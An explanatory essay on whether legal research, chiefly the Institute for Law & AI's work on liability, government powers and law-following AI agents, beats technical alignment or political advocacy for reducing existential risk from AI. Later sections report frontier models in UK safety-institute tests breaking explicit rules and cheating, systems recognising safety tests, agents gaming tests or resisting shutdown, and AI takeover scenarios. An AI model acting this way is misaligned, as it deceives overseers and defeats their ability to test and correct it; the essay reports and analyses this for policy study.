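# Is legal research a high-impact way to reduce existential risk from AI?

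## The Legal Priorities Project, LawAI and the claim at issue

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) is an independent legal research organisation with hubs in Washington, DC, and Cambridge, England. It began as the Legal Priorities Project, which launched publicly in 2020. The founders wanted legal scholars to choose their questions by how much good the answers might do. They came to think that artificial intelligence raised the most important questions, and the organisation has concentrated on it since about 2023. Much of its early support came from people who worry that advanced AI could lead to human extinction. Others who share that worry would rather see the same lawyers and money go into engineering work on AI systems or campaigns for stricter laws.

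An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of another permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. The definition covers a tyranny that nobody could ever overthrow, but not a war that killed millions and left the survivors able to rebuild. In *Existential Advocacy*, a study of lawyers who work on such risks, Bliss (2024) reports the best-known estimates, by the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at one in six. He put the risk from AI that does not share human aims at one in ten, from engineered pandemics at one in thirty, and from nuclear war and climate change at one in a thousand each. These are informed guesses, and Bliss notes that they could be wrong by several orders of magnitude and that another philosopher, William MacAskill, puts the total below one per cent.

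Concern about existential risk often goes with longtermism, the view that effects on people in the far future should weigh heavily in what we do now. Strong longtermism is the view that these effects matter most. MacAskill, quoted in *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022), calls improving the long-term future "a key moral priority of our time". He also helped found effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out from evidence how to do the most good with given resources. Both sets of ideas have critics. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) points out that doubts about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe make poverty, global health and climate change relatively more attractive causes.

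Those doubts don't necessarily change how legal research ranks against other ways of reducing the risk. All of these approaches target the same risk, so halving the estimate of that risk halves the value of each and leaves their order unchanged. The order changes only if the doubts apply to one route to catastrophe in particular, such as an AI escaping human control, which engineers can address more directly than most lawyers can.

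### What the claim includes

Legal research here means work on what the law is, what it permits and how legislators should write it. It includes law review articles, memos and draft bills. Technical alignment is research on making AI systems reliably do what their developers or users intend. Political advocacy is work to persuade lawmakers, officials and voters to adopt a policy, including by lobbying and campaigning.

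People who call legal research a high-impact way to reduce existential risk from AI may mean any of three things. The first is that statutes, court rulings and treaties can make a catastrophe less likely. The second is that legal research changes law. This is a separate claim, because legislators can ignore good research and can write good laws without it. The third is that legal research is the best use of an additional person or dollar. Only the third claim is a guide to what a donor or law graduate should do, and it can be false even if the other two are true.

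Suppose a state legislature is about to pass a safety statute for AI developers, and a research group's memo persuades the drafters to rewrite a definition so vague that a court would have struck the statute down. Legal research has then changed the law, and the law mattered if the statute makes a catastrophe less likely. The research's counterfactual impact is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. If the legislature's own lawyers would have caught the flaw a week later, the memo only got it fixed a week sooner. Even if nobody else would have noticed, the researcher's salary might have reduced the risk more if it had been spent on alignment research or on the campaign that got the bill to a vote.

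Effective altruists usually compare causes by importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little others are doing) and tractability (how much additional work would help). In a stricter version, importance is the good done by solving one per cent more of the problem, tractability is the percentage of the problem that a one per cent increase in resources would solve, and neglectedness is the percentage by which one more dollar would increase those resources. The product of the three is the good that the extra dollar does. Nobody can estimate these numbers for AI law with any confidence, but the formula is still useful for showing what an argument leaves out. For instance, evidence that few lawyers work on AI risk shows that the problem is neglected, but not whether more lawyers would help.

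### From a student group to an institute

The idea for the Legal Priorities Project arose in the effective altruism group at Harvard Law School in autumn 2018, according to the project's introductory post. Christoph Winter, a legal scholar then at the Mexican university ITAM and at Harvard, led the project. The other founding members were Cullen O'Keefe, Eric Martínez and Jonas Schuett. Accounts of the founding year differ. LawAI's page about itself, *Practical legal analysis for AI policy*, traces the institute's roots to 2019. *Institute for Law and AI*, an entry on the EA Forum, effective altruism's main discussion site, puts the founding in 2020 and dates the introductory post to 30 August of that year. The team had already started work and run a first summer fellowship before it published the post.

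The Legal Priorities Project was modelled on the Global Priorities Institute at Oxford, whose research agenda ranked academic questions by their potential to do good over the long term. *Legal Research Priorities in Climate Change*, an early discussion paper by Condon, Winter and Schuett, proposed doing the same within particular fields of law. At its launch the project listed four areas: AI, synthetic biology, extreme climate change and institutional design. By the time Winter, Schuett and colleagues published the full research agenda in January 2021, meta-research had replaced climate change, and space governance and animal law were listed as possible further areas.

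The agenda argued that setting priorities in legal research was both important and neglected. This argument concerns how to choose among legal questions, as did Winter's remark on the podcast Hear This Idea (2021) that legal scholarship should "prioritize among possible research questions". A tenured law professor who accepts it can easily change topic. But a donor deciding whether to fund a lawyer or an engineer needs a broader claim about how legal research compares with other work.

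In its early years, the Legal Priorities Project ranked engineered pandemics close to AI among its concerns. Its 2022 annual report, published in May 2023, describes interviews with biosecurity experts and a survey that asked them which legal interventions looked most promising. A separate internal report covered lawsuits as a way to protect the long-term future. The project's research into what it should prioritize covered AI and biosecurity "in particular". In the annual report, the project announced that AI would become more central.

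The project gave several reasons. Expected timelines to transformative AI had shortened, and ChatGPT and GPT-4 had made policymakers and legal academics more willing to take AI seriously. The work had also become more tractable, because researchers had begun to agree on measures that looked robust, such as safety evaluations and controls on computing power, which gave lawyers concrete proposals to work on. Academics and officials had grown more wary of longtermism after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been effective altruism's most prominent donor. Finally, the project expected diminishing returns from further work on general legal protection for future generations, where it thought it had already made its case.

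The Legal Priorities Project moved to AI partly because it judged that legal work would reduce the most risk there, and partly to suit what audiences would listen to. It reasoned that if transformative AI came soon, an American company would probably build it, so the project turned towards US law. It also moved from journal articles to reports and primers, which reach officials sooner, and cut back on work such as surveys of law professors, which belonged to a strategy with longer timelines.

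The 2022 report also placed legal research within a theory of change, an explicit chain of steps from an organisation's daily work to its final goal. The project saw its comparative advantage in one of the six steps, which was to identify what key actors could do about a given risk scenario, judge which of those actions they should take, and establish which ones the law allowed or required. It looked to other organisations for much of the work before and after that step. On this account, the value of a legal memo depends partly on whether others have understood the danger correctly and whether others are willing to act.

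The Legal Priorities Project shifted its focus to AI before it changed its name to LawAI. Its *LPP Summer Research Fellowship in Law & AI 2023* dealt only with AI. According to the EA Forum's dated list, a post announcing three new reports still linked to the old website on 28 November 2023. On 7 February 2024, LawAI described itself as "formerly the Legal Priorities Project" when advertising its next fellowship. The name therefore probably changed in the ten weeks between those dates.

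### Money, staff and applicants

In 2022 the project had 6.1 full-time-equivalent staff, including 3.6 researchers, and spent about $1.1 million. It aimed to raise at least as much for 2023 so that it could continue operating at the same level. LawAI's *Annual Report 2025* lists expenses of $5.1 million, 71 per cent of them for staff, and a team that grew from 20 to 28 during the year. LawAI expects to grow by half in each of the next two years, which would bring it to about 63 people. It is large for a group of legal scholars, though small compared with the industry it studies. According to the report, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation runs on roughly $10 million a year, about twice LawAI's spending.

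Interest in LawAI's fellowships has grown much faster than its staff. It received 6,089 applications in 2025, up from 638 in 2024. Part of the increase came from a winter round that LawAI added, but the summer fellowship alone drew 4,971 applications, nearly eight times the 2024 total. According to the Legal Priorities Project, the first summer fellowship, in 2020, had 72 applicants for six places.

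For a law student weighing a career, those numbers suggest that the field is attractive, but also that a fellow who turned down a place would have a capable replacement, which lowers the counterfactual impact of accepting. Experienced people were harder to find, at least in 2022, when the project said its main bottleneck was hiring senior legal researchers who already knew the literature on existential risk. It advertised four senior positions, received 79 applications and hired one person. If that shortage persists, an experienced administrative lawyer who understands AI adds far more than another promising graduate, and donations do the most good when they pay for supervision.

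The Legal Priorities Project began with two rounds of funding from Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. According to the EA Forum, by July 2022 it had also received nearly $1.2 million from the Future Fund, which was FTX's philanthropic arm, more than $260,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and more than $130,000 from Effective Altruism Funds. Open Philanthropy, another large effective altruist funder, recommended $170,000 for general support and made a further grant of $75,000 towards the fellowship in law and AI. In its 2022 report, the project acknowledged that it had relied mainly on large effective altruist grantmakers and said it wanted to diversify its funding. The foundations and individual donors thanked in the 2025 report are not named, so readers cannot tell from it how far the project succeeded in diversifying.

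LawAI's *Support us* page directs donors who want an outside opinion to Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving. Founders Pledge's *Institute for Law and AI (LawAI)* recommends the institute as filling "an important and neglected niche in AI policy" and says it could use considerable additional funding. This endorsement supports further donations to LawAI and is evidence that its work is neglected and, less directly, that it is tractable. However, it does not estimate what the same money would achieve in alignment research or lobbying.

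### A broader mission

The organisation's stated purpose has changed along with its size. In 2020 it wanted to tackle "the world's most pressing problems", which it took to mean protecting future generations. In its 2022 report, it described research that "mitigates existential risk and promotes the flourishing of future generations". In the notice for its 2024 fellowship, it referred to "risks from transformative artificial intelligence", and by 2025 its mission was to promote "security, welfare, and the rule of law in the age of AI".

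The new wording does not necessarily mean that the people at the organization have changed their minds. Winter still writes in the 2025 report that legal decisions in the coming years will plausibly shape humanity's trajectory for decades, and the project said openly in 2023 that people were becoming less receptive to talk of longtermism. But security, welfare and the rule of law include much that has little to do with extinction. A donor who cares only about existential risk therefore cannot count the whole $5.1 million as spent on it, and would need to look at each project separately.

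Three teams do the research. US Law and Policy studies what powers regulators have or need, how rules might regulate AI through computing power, and how liability and insurance law will treat AI. EU Law interprets the European Union's AI Act, especially its rules for general-purpose models and their enforcement. Legal Frontiers develops ideas for problems that more capable systems would bring, including law-following AI, the proposal that developers design AI agents to refuse illegal actions even when told to take them.

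This work has become harder to distinguish from political advocacy. In 2022 the project thought it was better placed to give policymakers research than to try to persuade them, partly because its staff had little direct policy experience. By 2025 LawAI was drafting model legislation and briefing congressional staff on a proposed federal moratorium on state AI laws. Answering a legislator's question about what a bill would do is clearly legal research, but Winter was asking politicians to adopt a policy when he urged the European Parliament in July 2025 to strengthen the European AI Office, the EU body that oversees general-purpose models.

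## The case for legal research

LawAI's founders set out the argument for its work before they had written most of its memos, briefings and model bills. *Legal Priorities Research*, the 2021 agenda by Winter, Schuett and colleagues, bases that argument on importance and neglect. It does not make tractability a main claim, although the Legal Priorities Project used tractability to choose topics. When asked about nuclear security after its launch, the project replied that it wanted problems that were "immensely relevant", neglected and tractable, and that nuclear security might be less neglected than the rest.

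The work matters because the risks are large and threaten many people, most of whom have not been born. According to Bliss, the agenda bases a duty to protect those people mainly on utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise well-being, but also on moral traditions that start from duties or from good character. Legislators usually write rules after someone gets hurt and a court or an inquiry finds out why. Nobody can do that after an extinction, so lawyers who want to prevent one have to start before there is an accident to learn from.

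### Whether the case needs longtermism

Most of the advocates Bliss studied doubted strong longtermism. When he suggested a name for their sense of responsibility that referred to the astronomical value of future lives, they rejected it, partly because it implied strong longtermism. Many stressed that an existential catastrophe would also harm people alive today, and that precautions against it overlap with precautions against smaller disasters. Winter told Hear This Idea in 2021 that a legal scholar can set priorities without being a longtermist, provided the assumptions are explicit.

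A rough calculation supports them. Suppose there is a one per cent chance that AI kills everyone alive, a tenth of Ord's figure for an existential catastrophe from AI. With eight billion people, that comes to 80 million expected deaths. Bliss reports that effective altruists put the cost of saving a life through global health work at roughly $2,000 to $5,000. At $5,000 per life, the $5.1 million that LawAI spent in 2025 would save 1,020 people. To match that, LawAI would have to cut the one per cent risk by about one part in 80,000. Nobody can measure a change that small, so the calculation shows only that the case can succeed without counting future people. It is not a reason to prefer lawyers to engineers, whose work could pass the same test.

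Longtermism matters more to the choice among legal projects. For someone who counts only people alive today, a disaster that kills one billion people is an eighth as bad as one that kills all eight billion. A strong longtermist would put nearly all their resources into preventing extinction, and would see less value in laws that mainly limit smaller accidents.

### Neglect in 2021 and in 2026

Legal research on existential risk was clearly neglected in 2021. Richard Posner and Cass Sunstein, the two most cited scholars in American legal academia, had written books on catastrophes, but Bliss notes that neither connected them to the research on existential risk. Effective altruists also ignored law. One of Bliss's interviewees recalled a belief in the movement that "litigation is useless, law is useless", and law students interested in its causes used to be told to take well-paid jobs and donate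 their salaries.

AI law as a whole is no longer neglected. The EU's AI Act has 113 articles and 13 annexes, and companies that sell AI in Europe need lawyers to interpret them. LawAI's growth also counts against the claim that legal research is neglected. A gift of $100,000 would have added nine per cent to the project's spending in 2022 but two per cent to LawAI's in 2025. On the stricter version of the neglectedness test, the gift now does less than a quarter as much good, unless the work has become more important or more tractable.

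LawAI argues that the need has grown too. Winter points out that the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the European AI Office and the UK AI Security Institute each run on less than €190 million a year, the amount Meta reportedly offered one researcher. Agencies this small will need outside help with difficult legal questions. But a shortage of officials is at least as good a reason to fund the agencies, or train people to work in them, as to fund research.

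The legal questions that remain neglected are the ones nobody will pay to have answered. A company will buy advice on how to comply with the AI Act, but it has little reason to buy advice on what a government could lawfully do in the first week of an AI emergency. A donor who funds that research is therefore less likely to be paying for work a law firm would have done anyway.

### How the lawyers chose their work

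The tractability of legal research depends partly on whether researchers choose the right projects. Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, spent five months inside the Legal Priorities Project in 2021 and 2022 and observed 59 online meetings. Over three years he also interviewed 53 people there and at other organisations working on existential risk. He calls the way they choose projects the "priorities methodology".

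The project's staff started from a moral goal and, at least in principle, no loyalty to any cause, then worked backwards. Their internal map of the project's theory of change ended in a world where humanity's long-term potential is safe, a goal they called "far too vague to guide our decision-making". One chain on the map led back from that goal to policymakers who know and value research on existential risk. This required affiliates in policy jobs and relationships with policymakers, so the project first had to get to know the organisations already doing policy outreach. If new evidence changed a goal further up the chain, the staff were supposed to reconsider their daily work.

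They also compared each option with its alternatives, including doing nothing. Before commenting on a planned UN declaration on future generations, the staff debated at length whether their comments would change anything and how else they could use the time. In an internal report on litigation, they reminded themselves to consider the chance that a legislature or government would take up an issue anyway. Such habits are rare among public interest lawyers. Bliss cites research from 2008 in which only 14 per cent of their organisations had extensive formal decision-making processes. But it is easy to improve on doing nothing, and a donor needs the harder comparison between a legal researcher and an alignment researcher on the same salary.

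After the five months, Bliss kept attending the project's meetings and joined its discussions of strategy. He presented early findings to the staff and invited participants to comment on a draft. He generally agrees that existential risk matters and that these advocates are taking useful steps. He acknowledges that researchers who become members may portray a group too favourably, but he thinks this group's habit of inviting criticism reduces that danger.

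His study is good evidence of how these lawyers reasoned, since he watched them do it and reports their disagreements. But he did not measure what their work changed, so the study cannot show that their reasoning led them to the right work. Measuring that would be hard for anyone. One interviewee said that cutting the chance of catastrophe from 15 to 10 per cent would be a major win, but nobody could observe such a fall directly, let alone establish who had caused it.

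### What legal academics think law can do

In *Is Legal Longtermism Common Sense?*, Martínez and Winter (2022) looked for evidence of tractability in the opinions of legal scholars. They surveyed 516 legal academics at leading universities across the English-speaking world, of whom 88.6 per cent were professors and 80.4 per cent were at least somewhat liberal (Harris, *Paper summary*).

The respondents rated, from 0 to 100, how much their country's legal system protects the welfare of various groups and how much it should. They thought the law should protect people living in the far future two and a half to three times as much as they thought it does now. This was roughly how much they thought it already protects people living today. A separate survey of more than 1,000 American adults produced a similar pattern.

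Martínez and Winter also asked whether there are feasible, predictable ways for law to influence the long-term future. For a future at least 100 years away, 74.5 per cent of respondents agreed, falling to 40.9 per cent for one at least 1,000 years away. AI came last among the specific risks. The Environmental Law Institute's *Protecting Future Generations*, which reviews the survey from the standpoint of climate law, reports that 84 per cent saw feasible mechanisms for climate change, 66 per cent for nuclear war, 65 per cent for biological risks and 56 per cent for AI. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the figure for AI might be higher today.

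The result for environmental law casts doubt on the rest. More respondents saw such mechanisms in environmental law (86 per cent) than in law as a whole, although any mechanism in environmental law is also a mechanism in law. Winter said on Hear This Idea that he and Martínez suspected the conjunction fallacy, people's tendency to judge a specific claim more likely than a general one that includes it. Many respondents were probably reporting an impression of environmental law, without a particular mechanism in mind.

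Law professors know which arguments a court might accept, so it is informative that 51 per cent saw a reasonable basis in existing doctrine for letting people who will live more than a century from now bring a lawsuit, presumably through a representative. Harris reports that about 73 per cent at least somewhat agreed that legal methods are among the most predictable and feasible ways to help people a century from now. This is weaker evidence, because law professors have a professional interest in thinking that law matters, and engineers might well express the same confidence in engineering. Law professors also have no special knowledge of whether AI will be dangerous or whether a statute would restrain it.

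The record of existing constitutions is a better test, and it is mixed. About a third of the world's constitutions mention future generations. Winter told Hear This Idea that the constitutions of Nigeria and South Sudan provided for funds to protect future generations, but that neither country created them. But in 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court ruled against a national climate law partly for the sake of future generations, so such clauses can matter where courts are strong.

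In a comment on Martínez and Winter's article, a reader using the name Pyrrhon von Elis objected that lawmakers can write little more than mission statements if they cannot define what would violate "securing the future." This is a serious problem for broad constitutional rights, but less so for rules about what an agency or a developer must do this year. Most legal research on AI risk now concerns such rules.

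### Preparing government powers in advance

Legislators may restrict the wrong things if they regulate AI early, but they may lose the chance to regulate it at all if they wait. LawAI therefore proposes policies that build governments' ability to act later without committing them to one forecast of how AI will develop, an approach it calls radical optionality.

The work starts with the powers governments already have. Winter complained in 2021 that people debate new rules for a technology without checking how existing law would apply, and said he could not imagine a country with no general laws on developing products safely. LawAI studies what powers American regulators have to make rules, gather information, check compliance and punish violations, then what new powers they would need and how to create them. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 shows why this is useful, because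 it relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950, rather than a new statute, to make developers report on their most powerful models. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, which is a reason to write some of these powers into legislation as well.

A government also needs technical experts and something it can measure and regulate. In 2025 researchers at LawAI and elsewhere published a plan for bringing technical experts into the US government quickly during a national security crisis involving AI. Other work at LawAI concerns computing power, which is easier to detect, count and withhold than data or algorithms and has an unusually concentrated supply chain. Lawmakers can write a rule that applies only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computing power, and let an agency adjust the threshold. Otherwise, if developers learn to build equally dangerous models with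 less computing power, the rule won't cover them.

This kind of preparation is useful under many forecasts. The plans and procedures cost the government little if progress in AI stalls, and they let officials act without first spending months in court over their authority if the danger grows. But preparation only works if officials recognise the danger in time. Someone who expects a sudden jump in capabilities, or thinks the danger is already clear, would want a binding limit now.

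A government could use emergency powers over AI to entrench itself, and a permanent tyranny would also be an existential catastrophe. Expiry dates and court review would reduce that risk. Drafting these safeguards well takes legal skill, so the risk is also a reason to have careful lawyers write the powers.

### Damages for near misses

Liability law normally makes people pay for harm after they cause it, and the prospect of paying encourages them to take care. After an extinction, nobody would be left to sue, so a developer that considers only its own finances can ignore that part of the risk. Gabriel Weil, a law professor at Touro University, has proposed that courts make up for this by awarding punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim, after smaller accidents that could have turned into catastrophes.

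Suppose an AI system has a 0.01 per cent chance of causing $10 trillion in harm that no court could ever make the developer pay for. The expected harm is 0.0001 × $10 trillion, or $1 billion. The system also has a one per cent chance of a near miss, such as an agent that breaks into a power company's network and does limited damage before engineers happen to notice. For the developer's expected liability to equal the expected harm, the damages for a near miss must be $1 billion ÷ 0.01, or $100 billion. In general, the award must equal *pH/q*, where *p* is the chance of the catastrophe, *H* is the harm it would do and *q* is the chance of a near miss, so rarer near misses require larger awards.

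Few companies could pay $100 billion. A developer with $20 billion in assets can lose only $20 billion before it goes bankrupt, so a one per cent chance of a $100 billion near miss costs it $200 million in expectation, a fifth of the expected harm to others.

Weil would therefore also require developers to carry insurance. An insurer that covers the whole $100 billion will charge about $1 billion plus a margin, which the developer must pay whether or not anything goes wrong. The developer can lower the premium by making the system safer, and the insurer has a reason to check that the system is safer. If no insurer will sell that much cover, the developer cannot release the system until someone persuades insurers that it is safe.

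The calculation depends on numbers that nobody knows. A jury that put the chance of catastrophe at 0.1 per cent would award ten times as much as one that put it at 0.01 per cent. The $10 trillion figure is also far too low for extinction. At $10 million per life, close to the value American regulators use, eight billion deaths come to $80,000 trillion, and the award in the example rises to $800 trillion, more than all the wealth in the world. Liability can therefore price only part of the risk, and it does nothing if the catastrophe happens without a near miss first.

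American constitutional law is another obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that punitive awards will rarely be lawful if they greatly exceed nine times the compensatory damages. If a near miss did $50 million in damage, an award of $100 billion would be 2,000 times as much. Judges or legislators would need a way around that limit, and legal researchers would have to work out whether one exists, because engineers and campaigners aren't trained to do so.

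Winter has suggested that criminal law might apply to the same conduct sooner. He told Hear This Idea that some laws punish an arsonist more heavily if someone was in the house, even if that person escaped unhurt, and that an arsonist may face punishment for the danger even if the house was empty. He thought developing transformative AI without making sure it won't go "horribly wrong" might already count as an offence of this kind. If so, a prosecutor would not need to wait for an accident, but would still have to convince a court that the danger was real.

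### AI agents that obey the law

Law-following AI would build legal limits into AI agents, whereas damages and regulations change what companies do. Agents are systems that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Winter set out the design in the *Fordham Law Review* in 2025. They care most about core parts of criminal and constitutional law, and about settings such as government where an agent could do the most damage. They think it is no longer necessary to translate statutes into computer code, as earlier legal scholars had imagined doing, because AI models can already read laws and reason about them in ordinary language.

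The proposal could reduce existential risk because most of the ways an AI might seize power, such as hacking, fraud and murder, are already illegal for humans. It would not help with actions that are dangerous but legal, and it would work only if engineers could make an agent reliably obey rules, which is the problem alignment researchers are trying to solve.

A court cannot imprison an AI agent, and a fine has little effect on a system that owns nothing. The Fordham article proposes placing legal duties directly on agents, much as the law does with corporations, but people would still have to enforce those duties. Before buying an agent, governments could require its developer to show that it refuses illegal orders. Regulators could require the same for other high-stakes uses, and courts could hold developers or users liable when an agent breaks the law.

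In 2025, Winter urged the European Parliament to require law-following AI, partly on democratic grounds. Rulers who want to break the law have always needed soldiers, police officers and clerks to carry out their orders, and some of those people refuse. A ruler with enough obedient AI agents would not need them, but agents that refused illegal orders would preserve this check on power. Because elected legislatures write the laws, voters would also have more say over how law-following agents behave than if a company alone chose the agents' values.

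The democratic argument is weaker where a ruler controls the legislature and can make the order legal. Constitutional limits help only if they are hard to change and the agents can tell a valid amendment from a sham one.

In work published by LawAI, Matthijs Maas and Tobi Olasunkanmi extended the design to treaties. States would designate a treaty as binding on their AI agents, and each agent would follow its government's instructions except where doing so would violate the treaty. Two governments that distrusted each other could then agree to limit cyberattacks, for example, and deploy agents that would refuse to carry out a forbidden one. International law has few enforcers, so agents that complied without being forced to would be valuable. But each government would have to verify that the agents the other deployed followed the treaty and that the other had no agents that didn't. Agents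 trained in different countries might also interpret the same clause differently, so the governments would need to agree in advance on who decides what it means.

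## The case for technical alignment or political advocacy instead

Nobody can yet reliably make an AI system obey a rule that it has some reason to break. People who prioritize technical alignment therefore object that law-following AI depends on already having solved the very problem its supporters hope it will ease. They argue that donors should fund work on solving that problem instead.

### Teaching a system to obey

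In a 2020 online discussion with O'Keefe, the machine learning researcher Rohin Shah argued that nobody can write a definition of lawbreaking into a program, so engineers would have to train a system to recognise it. He argued that they might as well train the system to do what its user wants instead, without deceiving or manipulating the user, which would be more useful and probably no harder. Courts could then hold users responsible for their systems' crimes, and police with capable AI systems could catch the offenders.

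O'Keefe replied that law is unusually good to train a system on, because the authoritative texts are public and courts exist to settle what they mean. He also worried about a user who supervises an agent loosely, profits when it breaks the law and never asks how. An agent loyal only to its user might hide the evidence.

Two years later, O'Keefe (2022) accepted in *Law-Following AI 1* that following the law could not replace following a user's intentions. He said he might recommend grants for work on law-following AI, provided it didn't distract people from "more important alignment issues". One commenter thought building a law-following AI was strictly harder than building one that lets people switch it off, since "let people switch you off" could be one of the laws. Developers could start with a shorter list of laws without this rule, but then nobody could be sure of stopping the agent when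 the list proved incomplete.

Part of *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) discusses law-following as a form of AI alignment. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026), by Noam Kolt, O'Keefe and others, separates the problem of specifying how AI systems should act from the problem of making them comply. Law offers centuries of material on the first problem. On the second, the paper describes the results of current methods as mixed: users can still persuade systems to ignore their restrictions, and some systems recognise when someone is testing their safety.

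The ability to recognise a test is a particular problem for law-following AI. If a government will buy only agents that refuse illegal orders, it has to test them, and an agent that recognises the test can refuse such orders then and obey them afterwards.

Recent tests suggest that understanding the rules is no longer the main difficulty. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) counted a model as cheating if it went outside a task's scope or did something the rules explicitly prohibited, and the testers did not prompt any model to cheat. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol raised concerns about forbidden actions in a hacking exercise and then carried them out. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview recognised the rules but made exceptions to them.

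AISI had another language model check the full record of each model's reasoning and actions for cheating. This monitor may have missed some cases, so AISI treats its results as a minimum. According to The Decoder, AISI warned that more capable models could cause more harm even if they cheat no more often, because they could find more damaging methods that are harder to detect.

These tests support spending more on alignment, since some models recognised a rule and still broke it. But a legal standard could make a company reduce cheating if it knows how to and has not done so.

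### Whether sanctions could work on machines

The alignment-first objection applies to laws that depend on the AI system itself obeying them, and most laws don't depend on that. A licence requirement or an order to stop training a model binds the people who run a company, and it would be most useful if nobody had worked out how to align the model. The objection therefore counts much more against one of LawAI's projects than against legal research in general.

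Some economists think sanctions could restrain even a misaligned system. In *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, Thompson (2025) imagines a superintelligence that cares only about making paperclips and needs zinc that people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it. If it steals the zinc, the people can do nothing, or they can spend resources to recover it and punish the superintelligence, for example by limiting its electricity or computing power.

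Suppose the system gains 5 from buying the zinc and 10 from an unpunished theft, but loses 20 if people punish it. After a theft, people lose 8 if they do nothing and 3 if they respond. They will respond because they lose less that way, and the system can foresee this, so it buys. If they would lose 9 by responding, they would not carry out the threat, and the system would steal. If people would punish a theft but have only a chance *d* of catching the system, stealing is worth 10(1 − *d*) − 20*d* on average, which is more than 5 if *d* is below one in six.

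Thompson then considers a weaker humanity. If people cannot punish a superintelligence but can move to a rival one, each superintelligence has a reason not to take too much from them. If they cannot leave, a patient superintelligence still does better by taking a share of what they produce every year than by ruining them. Until it paid them in advance, people could also refuse to produce more than they need to survive. In Thompson's account, the worst outcome occurs only if people can neither punish nor escape the superintelligence and it cares little about the future.

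Much of this depends on human labour being useful to the AI. Once machines can do all the work more cheaply, a superintelligence loses little by getting rid of people. Fines and prison may also fail to deter AI agents because, as Kolt notes in *Governing AI Agents* (2025), agents do not by default value money or freedom. Thompson's sanctions partly avoid this problem, because almost any goal requires electricity and computing power. But Kolt adds that some agents may be able to resist being shut down, and the threat of a power cut would do little to deter them.

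A firm's budget might restrain its AI agents before any government acts. Pinter (2026), in *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, models agents that divide their computing capacity between useful work and an unauthorised task, such as passing a test without solving the problem. Each agent values both its score on the unauthorised task and its firm's profits, perhaps because those profits pay for its computing power. When agents divert more capacity, wages fall and each extra unit of useful work earns more, which gives agents more reason to return to useful work.

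In Pinter's model, though, diversion also makes a disaster affecting every firm more likely. If the disaster has probability *q* and leaves a fraction *ρ* of income, each dollar of profit is worth only 1 − *q* + *ρq* to the agent, while its score on the unauthorised task keeps its full value. If the disaster would destroy half of all income, a 10 per cent chance of it cuts the reward for useful work by 5 per cent, and a 50 per cent chance cuts it by 25 per cent, so market discipline weakens as the danger grows. Pinter finds that a small coordinated shift of spending from computing capacity to checking on agents can make people better off. Individual firms take the common risk as given, so someone would have to coordinate the shift, and regulation is an obvious way to do that.

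Ryan Greenblatt, a technical safety researcher, estimated the chance of an AI takeover at about 45 per cent if governments and companies try roughly as hard as they do now, and at about 7 per cent under a strong international agreement with enforcement and a slowdown. *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, a July 2026 essay by Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, executive director of the French think tank CeSIA, reports these figures and Greenblatt's later revision of the second to about 19 per cent. The revision reduces the estimated benefit of an agreement from 38 percentage points to 26.

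Both figures are one person's guesses, and part of the benefit comes from the time an agreement would give engineers. They also compare a world with an agreement to one without, whereas a donor can only make an agreement slightly more likely. On the later figures, work that made an agreement one percentage point more likely would cut the risk of takeover by about a quarter of a point. A new alignment technique could cut the risk by as much, but researchers would also have to get companies to use it.

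### Whether the field has too many researchers

If political agreement matters this much, it may be better to fund campaigners than lawyers. Jason Green-Lowe, who ran the advocacy group Center for AI Policy, argued in 2025 that people worried about AI had hired far too many researchers. He counted the equivalent of 202.5 full-time researchers working on AI governance in the United States and 55.75 advocates, a ratio of about 3.6 to one.

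He went through organisations' websites and LinkedIn profiles, counting fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and government relations and communications staff as advocates. He divided managers' and support staff's time according to what the rest of their organisation did. He left out government employees, technical alignment researchers and most professors, and did not publish the list of names. He also left out the ten people at his own organisation, because most of the large AI safety donors had refused to fund it and he expected nearly all ten to need other jobs. He had an obvious interest in the result, but this decision made little difference to the count, since adding all ten as advocates still leaves about three researchers for each advocate.

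Green-Lowe argues that research helps mainly by making advocates more effective, so it achieves little when there are few advocates. Suppose each researcher makes every advocate one percentage point more effective. With 200 researchers and 56 advocates, each advocate does as much work as three would without research. Hiring another advocate therefore adds the work of three unaided advocates, while hiring another researcher adds the work of 56 × 0.01, or 0.56. If the field had 500 advocates, another researcher would add the work of five and be the better choice.

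The one per cent figure is invented, and an average hides large differences. A lawyer whose draft bill made each of the 56 advocates ten percentage points more effective would add 5.6 units, nearly twice what another advocate would add. Some lawyers also reach officials without an advocate's help. A congressional aide who asks a researcher what a clause would do may change it after one phone call.

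Green-Lowe was mainly criticising abstract research, such as overviews of risk and lists of policy options. He thought it reasonable for 10 or 20 per cent of the field to draft laws, regulations and similar documents. LawAI's model legislation fits that description, and its briefings for congressional staff inform lawmakers even more directly. However, one of its research articles maps where, why and how to intervene in AI policy, which sounds close to what he objected to. Another proposes how American courts should decide whether injuries caused by AI agents were foreseeable. Green-Lowe would probably class it as commentary, but a judge could adopt the proposal without anyone lobbying Congress.

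Campaigners for a slowdown are constantly asked what would stop Chinese developers from overtaking American ones. LawAI's *How to Make an AI Deal With China* addresses that question, but it helps them only if somebody takes the proposal to officials. Research on law-following AI is further from any statute a legislature is likely to pass soon. Green-Lowe's criticism therefore seems fair for part of LawAI's work, probably the smaller part, although only a breakdown of staff time could show how large that part is.

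### Political will as the bottleneck

Segerie makes a similar case from Europe. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI. He wants at least as many advocates as researchers, perhaps three times as many. His think tank does this kind of advocacy, and he tells readers to discount his view accordingly.

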